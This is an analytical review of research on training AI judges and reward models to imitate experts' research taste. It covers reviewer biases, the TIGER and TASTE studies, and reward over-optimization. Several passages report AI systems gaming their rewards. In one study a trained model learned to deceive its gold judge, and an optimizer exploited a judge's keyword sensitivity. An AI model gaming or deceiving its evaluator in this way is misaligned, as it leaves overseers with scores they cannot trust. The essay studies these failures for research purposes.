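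In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested whether knowing who wrote a paper affects how reviewers judge it. They gave each paper submitted to a conference on web search and data mining two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. Tomkins and colleagues estimate these effects are equivalent to raising a paper's quality by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations.

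Reviewers in that experiment could bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names favoured papers from top institutions, so some of the difference may come from which reviewers chose which papers. The effect of seeing names also varies between settings. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions. Pleskac and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors, but also those whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist.

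A model trained on reviews by people who saw the authors' names could inherit this bias even if the names are deleted from its inputs, because text often hints at who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for the most prolific authors. A short pitch reveals less than a full paper, but it may still mention an expensive instrument or a topic that a few famous groups dominate, and the model could learn to prefer such topics. If the text gave no hint of who wrote it, the effect of prestige would be noise that averages out across many examples.

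Some of the biases that reviewers share are about wording. *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, a working paper, studied anonymous review of research proposals in which women's proposals received lower scores than men's. It attributes much of the gap to differences in how often men and women used broad and narrow words. The features of the text that predicted higher scores did not predict better work afterwards. This kind of bias is a particular problem when training AI to imitate experts, because word choice is among the easiest things for a language model to learn.

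### Unfamiliar ideas

Novelty is harder to study because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, came fairly close to a controlled test. They ran a grant competition with a US medical school for research on endocrine-related disease. It drew 150 short proposals, and 142 evaluators each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals without knowing who wrote them.

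Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for highly novel proposals. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise up to 1.1 points lower on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of the flaws in work they know well, and that people tend to misunderstand ideas that depart from established thinking. They think evaluators share these errors, so collecting more opinions can't fully correct them. They also found signs that the closest experts ranked the best proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less expert group did, so a bigger panel doesn't always provide better labels.

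The penalty for novelty might be deserved, since Boudreau and colleagues couldn't observe the proposals' true quality and acknowledge that highly novel ones may have had worse prospects on average. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied what happens to novel work after publication by following the citations of 1,056,936 articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to less likely combinations.

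Novel papers had more variable citation counts, and papers that built on highly novel work were more likely to be highly cited. But Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected and were cited less in the short term. Reviewers who mark down an unusual proposal may therefore be right about its most likely result but underestimate its chance of a large success. That mistake matters more to a laboratory seeking an occasional breakthrough than to one seeking reliable results.

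If these findings hold in their fields, the journal-tier labels in Gong and colleagues' training data would understate the value of novel work. Tong and colleagues' citation counts would also understate it for papers that are only a few years old. Pairing papers from the same period doesn't solve this, because the novel paper may take longer to collect citations.

Averaging reviewers' ratings can add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that rank proposals by average score are less likely to fund them. A proposal that three reviewers love and three dislike can get the same average as one that all six find acceptable. The first may be the more interesting one to test, but a model trained on averages can't tell them apart because averaging removes any information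 in the reviewers' disagreement.

There is also good evidence that journals are not generally biased against novel research. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected ones. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Journals favored conventionality more strongly, with a difference of 19.9 points. A paper can score well on both because the novelty measure uses its most unusual combinations of references and the conventionality measure uses its typical ones. Across all the journals, reviewers' recommendations hardly varied with novelty, so much of the preference for it came from editors.

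One likely reason for the difference from Boudreau and colleagues' result is that journals review finished work. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that researchers with a strange idea can win over sceptics by showing that it worked. A grant applicant with the same idea has no results to show. If this explanation is right, the bias against novelty should be worst in ratings of proposals without results, and those ratings are the most direct labels for research taste.

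### Ratings before and after the work

Citations and journal placements measure a proposal's quality indirectly. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested proposals more directly by having people carry them out. The ideas came from the group's earlier study, in which experts rated ideas about prompting techniques for language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The experts gave the AI ideas higher ratings.

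Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out these ideas. Each chose some preferred topics and then received a randomly selected idea, again without knowing its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. On average, they spent 103 hours. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. They completed 43 projects, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

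| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept nearly the same scores on everything except the overall rating, which fell by 0.63. The AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. These drops were significantly larger than those for the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. It was significant on most measures when they counted every review separately, a weaker test because reviews of the same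 project aren't independent.

Changes during the projects explain little of the fall. Researchers made about three changes to each idea, whatever its source. In six AI projects, they replaced a proposed human-rater study with an automatic evaluation, which was cheaper but less convincing. Excluding those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals tended to assume the ideas would work. One wrote of an AI idea that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method beat a simple baseline, how much computing it needed and which comparisons were missing. For example, a reviewer of one AI project complained that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

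The ratings were also poor at picking out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, and the correlation between excitement scores for AI ideas was −0.32. Noise explains part of this. If these panels were as reliable as the NeurIPS committees, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.6, even if both panels were judging the same thing. The estimates are also rough because the groups had only 19 and 24 projects, and a true correlation of around 0.3 is possible in either group.

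The study has other limits. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is quick and cheap to test, so the results may not carry over to projects that involve training models or collecting large datasets. Of the 66 people who started a project, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Carrying out an AI idea took 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for a human idea, although reviewers rated both sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the gap could be larger or smaller for current models.

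The final scores are expert opinions too, although the experts had seen the results. The before-and-after comparison can therefore show only errors that results can correct. If reviewers undervalue unfamiliar methods both before and after an experiment, their two sets of scores will agree and the comparison won't reveal the bias.

Even so, the study is a strong warning against rewarding a model based on ratings given before execution. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the first panel's average ratings would give the typical AI idea an overall score 0.79 points higher than the typical human idea. After execution, the human ideas scored 0.56 points higher. More ratings of the same proposals wouldn't have corrected this, because the reviewers shared the error.

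The human ideas' scores stayed stable, which suggests that experts can be fairly well calibrated, on average, about the kind of proposal they usually read. Perhaps researchers who can describe a method convincingly have usually thought about whether it will work, while a language model can write a convincing description without having done so. If so, a judge trained on ratings of human proposals would learn cues that are reasonably reliable for those proposals but misleading for the machine-written ones it has to score.

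## Models trained or tested on individual experts' ratings

Si and colleagues' results are directly relevant to Gu and colleagues' system, TIGER, because TIGER learns from one rater's opinions of machine-written ideas that nobody has carried out.

### Copying one researcher

The project began with 400 requests for research ideas that people had submitted to a platform called Hypogenic AI. Five language models each wrote one idea per request, for a total of 2,000. The five "researchers" who rated all of the ideas were two people, both PhD researchers, and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), which scored each idea on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement.

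Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the five raters, starting from Qwen3.8-27B and using that rater's ratings for 320 of the requests. They then measured each model's pairwise accuracy on the other 80 requests, both for its own rater and for the other four.

| Rater whose preferences the model had to predict | Trained on that rater | Trained on others of the same kind (human or AI) | Trained on raters of the other kind |
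|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 76.0–76.8% | 59.9–67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.9% | 83.6–91.3% | 60.3–71.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 82.7–90.7% | 60.0–71.7% |

A model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted the other's about 75% of the time, so most of what it learned applied to both. Training on the same researcher the model was tested on added only 2 percentage points for PhD 1 and 5 for PhD 2. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues chose which version of each reward model to keep partly by its accuracy on the same 80 test requests.

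Models trained on AI ratings were much worse at predicting people's preferences. The one trained on Haiku's ratings picked PhD 2's preferred idea only 46% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the inputs, since the models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with cheaper AI raters may get a model whose preferences differ from those of the people it was meant to imitate.

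The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because the ideas came from models of very different ability, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. A reward model could get many pairs right just by identifying which idea came from the stronger model. That ability is of little use in the next stage of training, where all the ideas come from one generator.

### Training the generator

In that stage, each reward model trains its own idea generator, which starts as Qwen3-8B. The generator writes eight ideas for each request. Another model rewrites each idea in plain language, so that hype can't raise its score, and the reward model scores the rewritten version. A separate language model judges the quality of the original version and deducts up to one point for each of five faults: misrepresenting the literature, repeating earlier work, infeasibility, unimportance and incoherence. Excessive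 length and bad formatting lead to further deductions.

The five quality deductions can total 5 points, while the PhD researchers' ratings span only 4, from −2 to 2. The generators trained for these researchers may therefore have learned as much from the general-purpose quality judge as from each researcher's taste.

One request asked for ideas about building practice environments in which language models learn to use tools. Before training, Qwen3-8B proposed developing "dynamic" environments with several interacting agents. The generator trained on Haiku's ratings proposed comparing two existing kinds of environment, one where explicit rules determine the result of each action and one where a language model improvises the result. The reward model gave the first idea 3.27 out of 7 and the second 4.64. The second idea is more specific and easier to test, though the experiment might still be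 dull.

To see whether the raters agreed with their reward models, Gu and colleagues showed each rater pairs of ideas, one from the rater's own generator and one from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. PhD 1 preferred the generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs (95% confidence interval roughly 46–78%) and PhD 2 in 17 of 30 (roughly 39–73%). These samples are too small to establish much. A generator exactly as good as GPT-4.1 would win at least 19 of 30 pairs about 10% of the time, and at least 17 about 29% of the time. Together, the two generators won 36 of 60 pairs, and the 95% interval of about 47–71% still includes 50%.

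The AI raters preferred their own generators in 43 to 52 of 76 pairs, and only Gemini's 52 is clearly better than an even split. Matching GPT-4.1 would be respectable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but GPT-4.1 was far behind the best models by 2026.

In 128 of 180 comparisons (71%), the three AI raters preferred the generator trained for them to one trained for another rater. This is a better test of whether a generator has learned an individual's taste than a comparison with GPT-4.1, which a generator might beat simply by writing better ideas. The result is good evidence that the method can pick up differences between raters, at least when the raters are language models. The PhD researchers didn't take part in this test.

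### What happened without the quality judge

Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and asked Terra to compare the results with the full version.

| Part removed | Wins for the reduced system | Wins for the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 7 | 69 |
| Reward model trained on Terra's ratings | 25 | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 31 | 45 |

The first row is the paper's most important result for anyone who plans to train on predicted approval. Without the quality judge, the generator's reward came almost entirely from a model of Terra's preferences, and Terra rejected its ideas 69 times out of 76. This is probably because the generator learned to raise the predicted score in ways that Terra itself didn't like, a problem known as over-optimization. Gu and colleagues had included the quality judge because they expected that without it, a generator would be rewarded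 for repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody had run.

Removing the personal reward model reduced performance less, as a generator trained on the quality judge alone still won a third of its comparisons with the full system. The third result, for neutral rewriting, could be due to chance. All three results depend on a single AI rater, Terra. Terra and the quality judge are both language models, so Terra may agree with the judge more than a human researcher would.

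Another comparison suggests that the reward model wasn't very good at choosing among similar ideas. Terra chose the trained generator's idea over plain Qwen3-8B's in 60 of 76 pairs. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight ideas and the reward model picked the best, Terra still chose the trained generator's idea in 60 of 76. The two baselines weren't compared directly, but picking the best of eight seems to have improved Qwen3-8B's results little or not at all.

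Nobody carried out any of TIGER's ideas, so the experiments can show whether a rater likes an idea but not whether the rater is right. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that judging the ideas' scientific impact would require doing the proposed studies.

### Testing models against AI safety researchers

In research on the safety of future AI systems, even running the proposed studies often wouldn't settle which proposal was better, because those systems don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict the preferences of experienced safety researchers.

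Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated those proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. After several rounds of automated selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One selection criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals, which Baig and colleagues thought improved quality but reduced novelty. The benchmark is therefore a weaker test of taste for unusual ideas.

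Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). Four of them rated each set of three proposals, spending about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more minutes per proposal and revised their scores. They also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

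Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. When researchers were strongly confident after discussion, their judgments agreed with those of the pair who hadn't taken part in that discussion 68% of the time, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgments made without discussion. The 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons, so the benefit of combining discussion with strong confidence is uncertain.

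Averaging partners' initial scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion did more than cancel out random noise. Recordings of the discussions help to explain why. An AI classifier sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.
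- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

The rest involved confusing text, the fit between proposal and question, or other causes. A short conversation can fix a misreading, and an experiment could in principle settle many of the disagreements about facts. But neither would necessarily settle how to weigh novelty against tractability, so somebody would still have to decide that for a model trained only on experimental results.

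For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored the proposals at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs. This left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. Other ways of applying the ten-pair limit gave between 70% and 82%, and agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

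The 77% figure is for choices that at least one expert found easy. Choosing between two decent proposals is often more like the unfiltered judgments, where agreement was close to chance. The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied about 40% of them, so a model could score badly because its choices differ from that researcher's.

### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models guessed at random and independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so the top score alone isn't good evidence that any of the tested models can predict these preferences.

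The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but models' explanations often relied on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

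Some of the models' failures seem to come from how they apply what they know. When five leading models were asked directly which proposal was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But for most of these models, novelty had almost no relationship with their overall choices, which mainly followed their views about importance. Those views were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences.

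Adding examples of the researchers' earlier ratings to the scoring instructions raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. This is a general risk of imitating experts, because such patterns can predict a person's next rating without capturing the reasons that would apply to a new kind of proposal.

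Newer models in Baig and colleagues' test didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, scored 51%, and three GPT-5.6 models released the same month each scored 48%. A score below chance on so few pairs may be bad luck, or the model may consistently choose proposals with some feature that these researchers dislike. Models have done much better on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which scores experimental results, but there they design experiments for a fixed problem rather than choose between proposals.

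### Why agreement can't measure superhuman taste

A future model with better judgment than the researchers wouldn't necessarily score higher on TASTE, because it would lose a point whenever it was right and the label was wrong.

The size of this effect depends on how often the labels are wrong. If two experts each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

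*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

This gives *p* ≈ 0.87. A judge that always knew the truth would therefore match the labels about 87% of the time, not 100%. (The equation has a second solution, 0.13, because two experts who are nearly always wrong also agree 77% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule that out.)

The calculation assumes that the researcher who supplied the label and the one who checked it are equally reliable. The labels may be more reliable, since Baig and colleagues required strong confidence for the labels but not for the checks. If the checkers are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement means the labels are right 95% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 95%.

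Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that on a fraction *s* of pairs, all the experts prefer the worse proposal, perhaps because it uses a fashionable method. On the remaining pairs their errors are independent, as before. Then

agreement between experts = *s* + (1 − *s*)·[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

perfect judge's score = (1 − *s*)·*p*

If agreement stays at 77% and the experts share a mistake on one pair in ten, a perfect judge scores about 76%, slightly below another expert's 77%. If they share a mistake on one pair in five, it scores about 66%. In that second case, a model that made the experts' shared mistakes but was right on every other pair would score 86%, 20 points above the perfect judge. A developer choosing between them by score would keep the biased model.

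This is unlikely to explain today's scores. If experts' errors were independent, a perfect judge would match about 98% of the labels that other researchers supported. Fable 5 matched 64% of the 63 labels that a majority of the outside researchers supported. Shared errors could lower the perfect judge's score, but they would have to affect about a quarter of all pairs to bring it down to 60%. Many models also changed their answers when the proposals switched places, which better judgment wouldn't explain. For now, a low score on TASTE probably means that a model is missing something the researchers can see. The measure will become less informative as models approach the researchers' level.

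The same problem affects tests that use a whole community's choices. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by similarity to what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions fairly well but did much worse on specific approaches. This scoring would count a proposal as a miss if the community should have pursued it but didn't.

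A test can avoid this ceiling by measuring whether a model's idea is better than the expert's, instead of whether it is the same. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A model can win such a comparison only if the grader can recognise a question that is better than the one the expert chose.

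## How optimizing for predicted approval magnifies bias

A judge with a small bias can still be accurate enough for most purposes. The bias becomes a problem when someone generates many ideas and keeps only those with the highest scores, because ideas the judge overrates are more likely to be kept.

Suppose that one idea in ten is on a fashionable topic, and that these ideas are no better than the rest. A judge measures quality perfectly, except that it adds one standard deviation to the score of every idea on that topic. It still picks the better idea in about 95% of pairs, because the bias matters only when exactly one of the two ideas is on the topic, and often not even then. But if a laboratory repeatedly generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, 52% of the ideas it keeps will be on that topic. If it generates 10,000 at a time, the share rises to 82%.

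### The best-scoring of 100 ideas

Most cues vary by degree, so a more general model is

*score* = *quality* + *cue*

where the cue is anything the judge rewards that has nothing to do with quality. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This judge is much worse than the previous one, with a pairwise accuracy of 75%.

The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √2, so the winning score averages 3.55. Quality and the cue vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, and the winner is about 1.8 standard deviations above average on both. Choosing on quality alone would have given an idea about 2.5 standard deviations above average in quality. The laboratory still gets a much better idea than a random pick, but that idea also has more of the cue than about 96%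 of the pool.

The results get worse if the judge is more biased, or if quality has a thinner upper tail than the cue. The table gives each quantity in its own standard deviations.

| Assumption | Quality, best of 100 | Cue, best of 100 | Quality, best of 10,000 | Cue, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, both normal | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cue has four times the variance, both normal | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
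| Equal variances, but quality is spread evenly from −1.7 to 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The last row describes a field where there is a limit to how good an idea can be, but not to how fashionable it can be. Choosing from 100 times as many ideas then yields one that is much more fashionable but only slightly better.

The winning idea's average quality can even fall as the pool grows. Suppose that one idea in 100 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, and the rest get no bonus. The cue's variance is still about 1. The best-scoring of 10 ideas has an average quality of 1.4, but the best-scoring of 100 has only 1.1, because a pool of 100 probably includes an idea with the phrase, and such an idea wins. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a judge's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier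 tail than quality does, the average quality of ideas above a score threshold falls back to the pool's average as the threshold rises.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify very small biases, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If eight ideas are equally good and the judge gives one of them an extra 0.01 for the cue, that idea's advantage is +2.65, the same as if the judge had given it an extra full point.

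### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize for a reward model's score before true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers to train and check smaller proxy models. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

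They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's:

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* after optimization and *Q*(*x*) its probability before. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-scoring one, known as best-of-*n* selection, has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 3.6 for *n* = 100. With *d* = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

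Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The coefficient *α* reflects how quickly optimization produces gains at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

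In the normal model above, quality never falls as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimization produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, but this stops being true once answers are long enough.

These experiments understate the problem for expert imitation because they treat the gold model as correct. If human raters overvalue fashionable topics, a gold model that stands in for them will too, and the scores it gives can keep rising while the ideas get worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture errors in the labels.

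Later work has filled in how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. The reason is fairly intuitive. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, so at best they identify the best of 2*M*, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that √(log *M*) explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gains.

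If the gain were exactly proportional, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about a quarter. This is discouraging for personal reward models such as those of Gu and colleagues, since one researcher can't supply anything like 300,000 comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only selecting and reweighting existing answers, not reinforcement learning, and their labels came from a model.

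### Amplification that researchers have measured

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using language-model judges and actual reinforcement learning. When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models nearly reached that judge's maximum score, but their gold score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge detailed rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the gold score still fell.

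One model trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to deceive the gold judge instead of doing the tasks well. Liu and colleagues found this when they read the outputs. Until then the problem had seemed solved, because the gold score kept rising. The same outputs also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on a popular creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, so a high score from an independent AI judge is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

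The same can happen without any change to a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimizer that discovered a judge's sensitivity to keywords, although nothing in its edit history had pointed to that sensitivity. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites that work's pass rates on 47 contract-analysis cases, which were 100% with an exploit and 68.1% for a clean baseline. It also warns against fitting a universal law to studies with such different tasks and measures.

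None of these experiments concerned research ideas. The nearest equivalent is Gu and colleagues' test of TIGER without its quality judge.

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on selection among research papers. The researchers had GPT-4o mini compare pairs of submissions to ICLR 2024, combined the results into a ranking of 7,158 papers, and accepted as many as the conference did. Measured by citations, the AI ranking selected papers as well as the human reviewers did. Its selections averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the reviewers' selections and 8.6 for a random selection.

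But the model's selections covered less novel topics than the human reviewers' and came more heavily from a few prestigious institutions. The model also accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, where reviewers accepted 50%, and 56% of those on robotics, where reviewers accepted 32%. The model and the reviewers chose from the same pool, so these differences measure amplification. Some of the difference in novelty may come from the mix of fields, though, because Zhang and colleagues measured it on the version of the ranking that didn't hold that mix constant. A developer who checked only the citation figures would have missed the narrowing.

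### Amplification that is only inferred

Several experiments show that AI judges favour prestigious authors, but they don't show that AI judges do so more than people. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 252 ICLR submissions and changed only the details about the author. Most ratings stayed the same, but when they differed, the higher rating usually went to the paper with the stronger institution. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher with the stronger institution in 25% of comparisons and with the weaker one in 7%. All nine models also favoured authors with 100 publications at top venues over authors with none.

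Ministral 8B's bias was larger than its whole-number ratings showed. It gave both institutions the same whole-number rating in 94% of comparisons. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the stronger institution scored higher in 69% of comparisons and the weaker one in 27%. Liu and colleagues used this kind of average as their training reward because it separates outputs more finely. A judge whose whole-number ratings look nearly neutral could therefore still steadily push a generator towards prestige.

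Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found smaller effects in 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers. A low-prestige affiliation reduced quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer. Howell and colleagues note that no human reviewers judged the same papers, so they can't say whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than people's. The Nobel laureate's name in Huber and colleagues' experiment had a far larger effect on human reviewers, but that experiment tested an extreme contrast in prestige. Even if an AI judge is no more biased than a human reviewer, it could do more harm by screening every proposal, because the biases of different human reviewers partly cancel out.

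The evidence on style is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that every model it compared with human reviewers listed poor writing as a weakness less often than they did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. This doesn't mean that the models rewarded polish. Three of them also mentioned original methods as a strength less often than people did, and several model families instead praised novel ways of framing a problem. A generator trained on such reviews might learn to reframe familiar methods, but the paper didn't test this. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists wordiness among the things that AI judges overvalue and cites cases where judges rewarded answers made up only of punctuation.

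Approval-based training should also reduce the variety of ideas. In a tournament like Tong and colleagues', an idea competes only with others written in response to the same published paper, so a generator isn't penalized for proposing the same popular approach for every paper. In the extreme, the generator would converge on a few safe ideas, a problem called diversity collapse. Rewards from experiments can cause the same problem. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written ideas differ systematically from human ones in how they frame opportunities and contributions, but neither project's main results measure how much the AI-written ideas differ from one another.

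It is also unclear how much Tong and colleagues' idea generator learned about good research. Three AI judges chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary language model replaced the citation-trained judge during training, the figure was still 73.0%. So most of the improvement didn't depend on citations, and some of it may reflect preferences that language models share.

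### Remedies

Hiding names works well against a judge that reacts to them. It isn't always enough for published papers, since GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers Howell and colleagues used before they altered the titles and abstracts. Machine-written ideas have no famous authors to hide, but prestige has already affected the labels the judge learned from.

Suppose that each label equals quality plus a bonus *a* for work from a famous laboratory. A judge trained only on the text learns

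E[*label* | *text*] = E[*quality* | *text*] + *a* · P(*famous laboratory* | *text*)

Removing the names doesn't remove *a*, the bonus for famous laboratories. Suppose the bonus is one point, and famous laboratories wrote 60% of the papers that use an expensive microscope and 20% of the rest. The judge will add 0.4 points to any proposal that mentions the microscope, even if such papers are no better. More data will make this estimate more precise without removing the bias, and a generator trained to maximize the judge's scores will often propose using the microscope.

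Hiding names from the reviewers who produce the labels addresses this, but nobody can make citations anonymous. A developer could also show the judge each author's affiliation during training, then enter the same affiliation for every idea when scoring. If the bonus is a fixed amount, the judge can learn to link it to the affiliation rather than the microscope.

**Matching pairs by institution** cancels out the prestige bonus, because both papers in a pair receive it. Tong and colleagues tested their judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs and on a separate set matched by topic, so the judges had learned more than which institutions are famous. But they were trained on ordinary pairs, and the test doesn't show that they were free of prestige bias. Tong and colleagues also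 say that such controls can't remove every bias in citations. For example, matching by institution doesn't remove the advantage of a fashionable topic within one laboratory.

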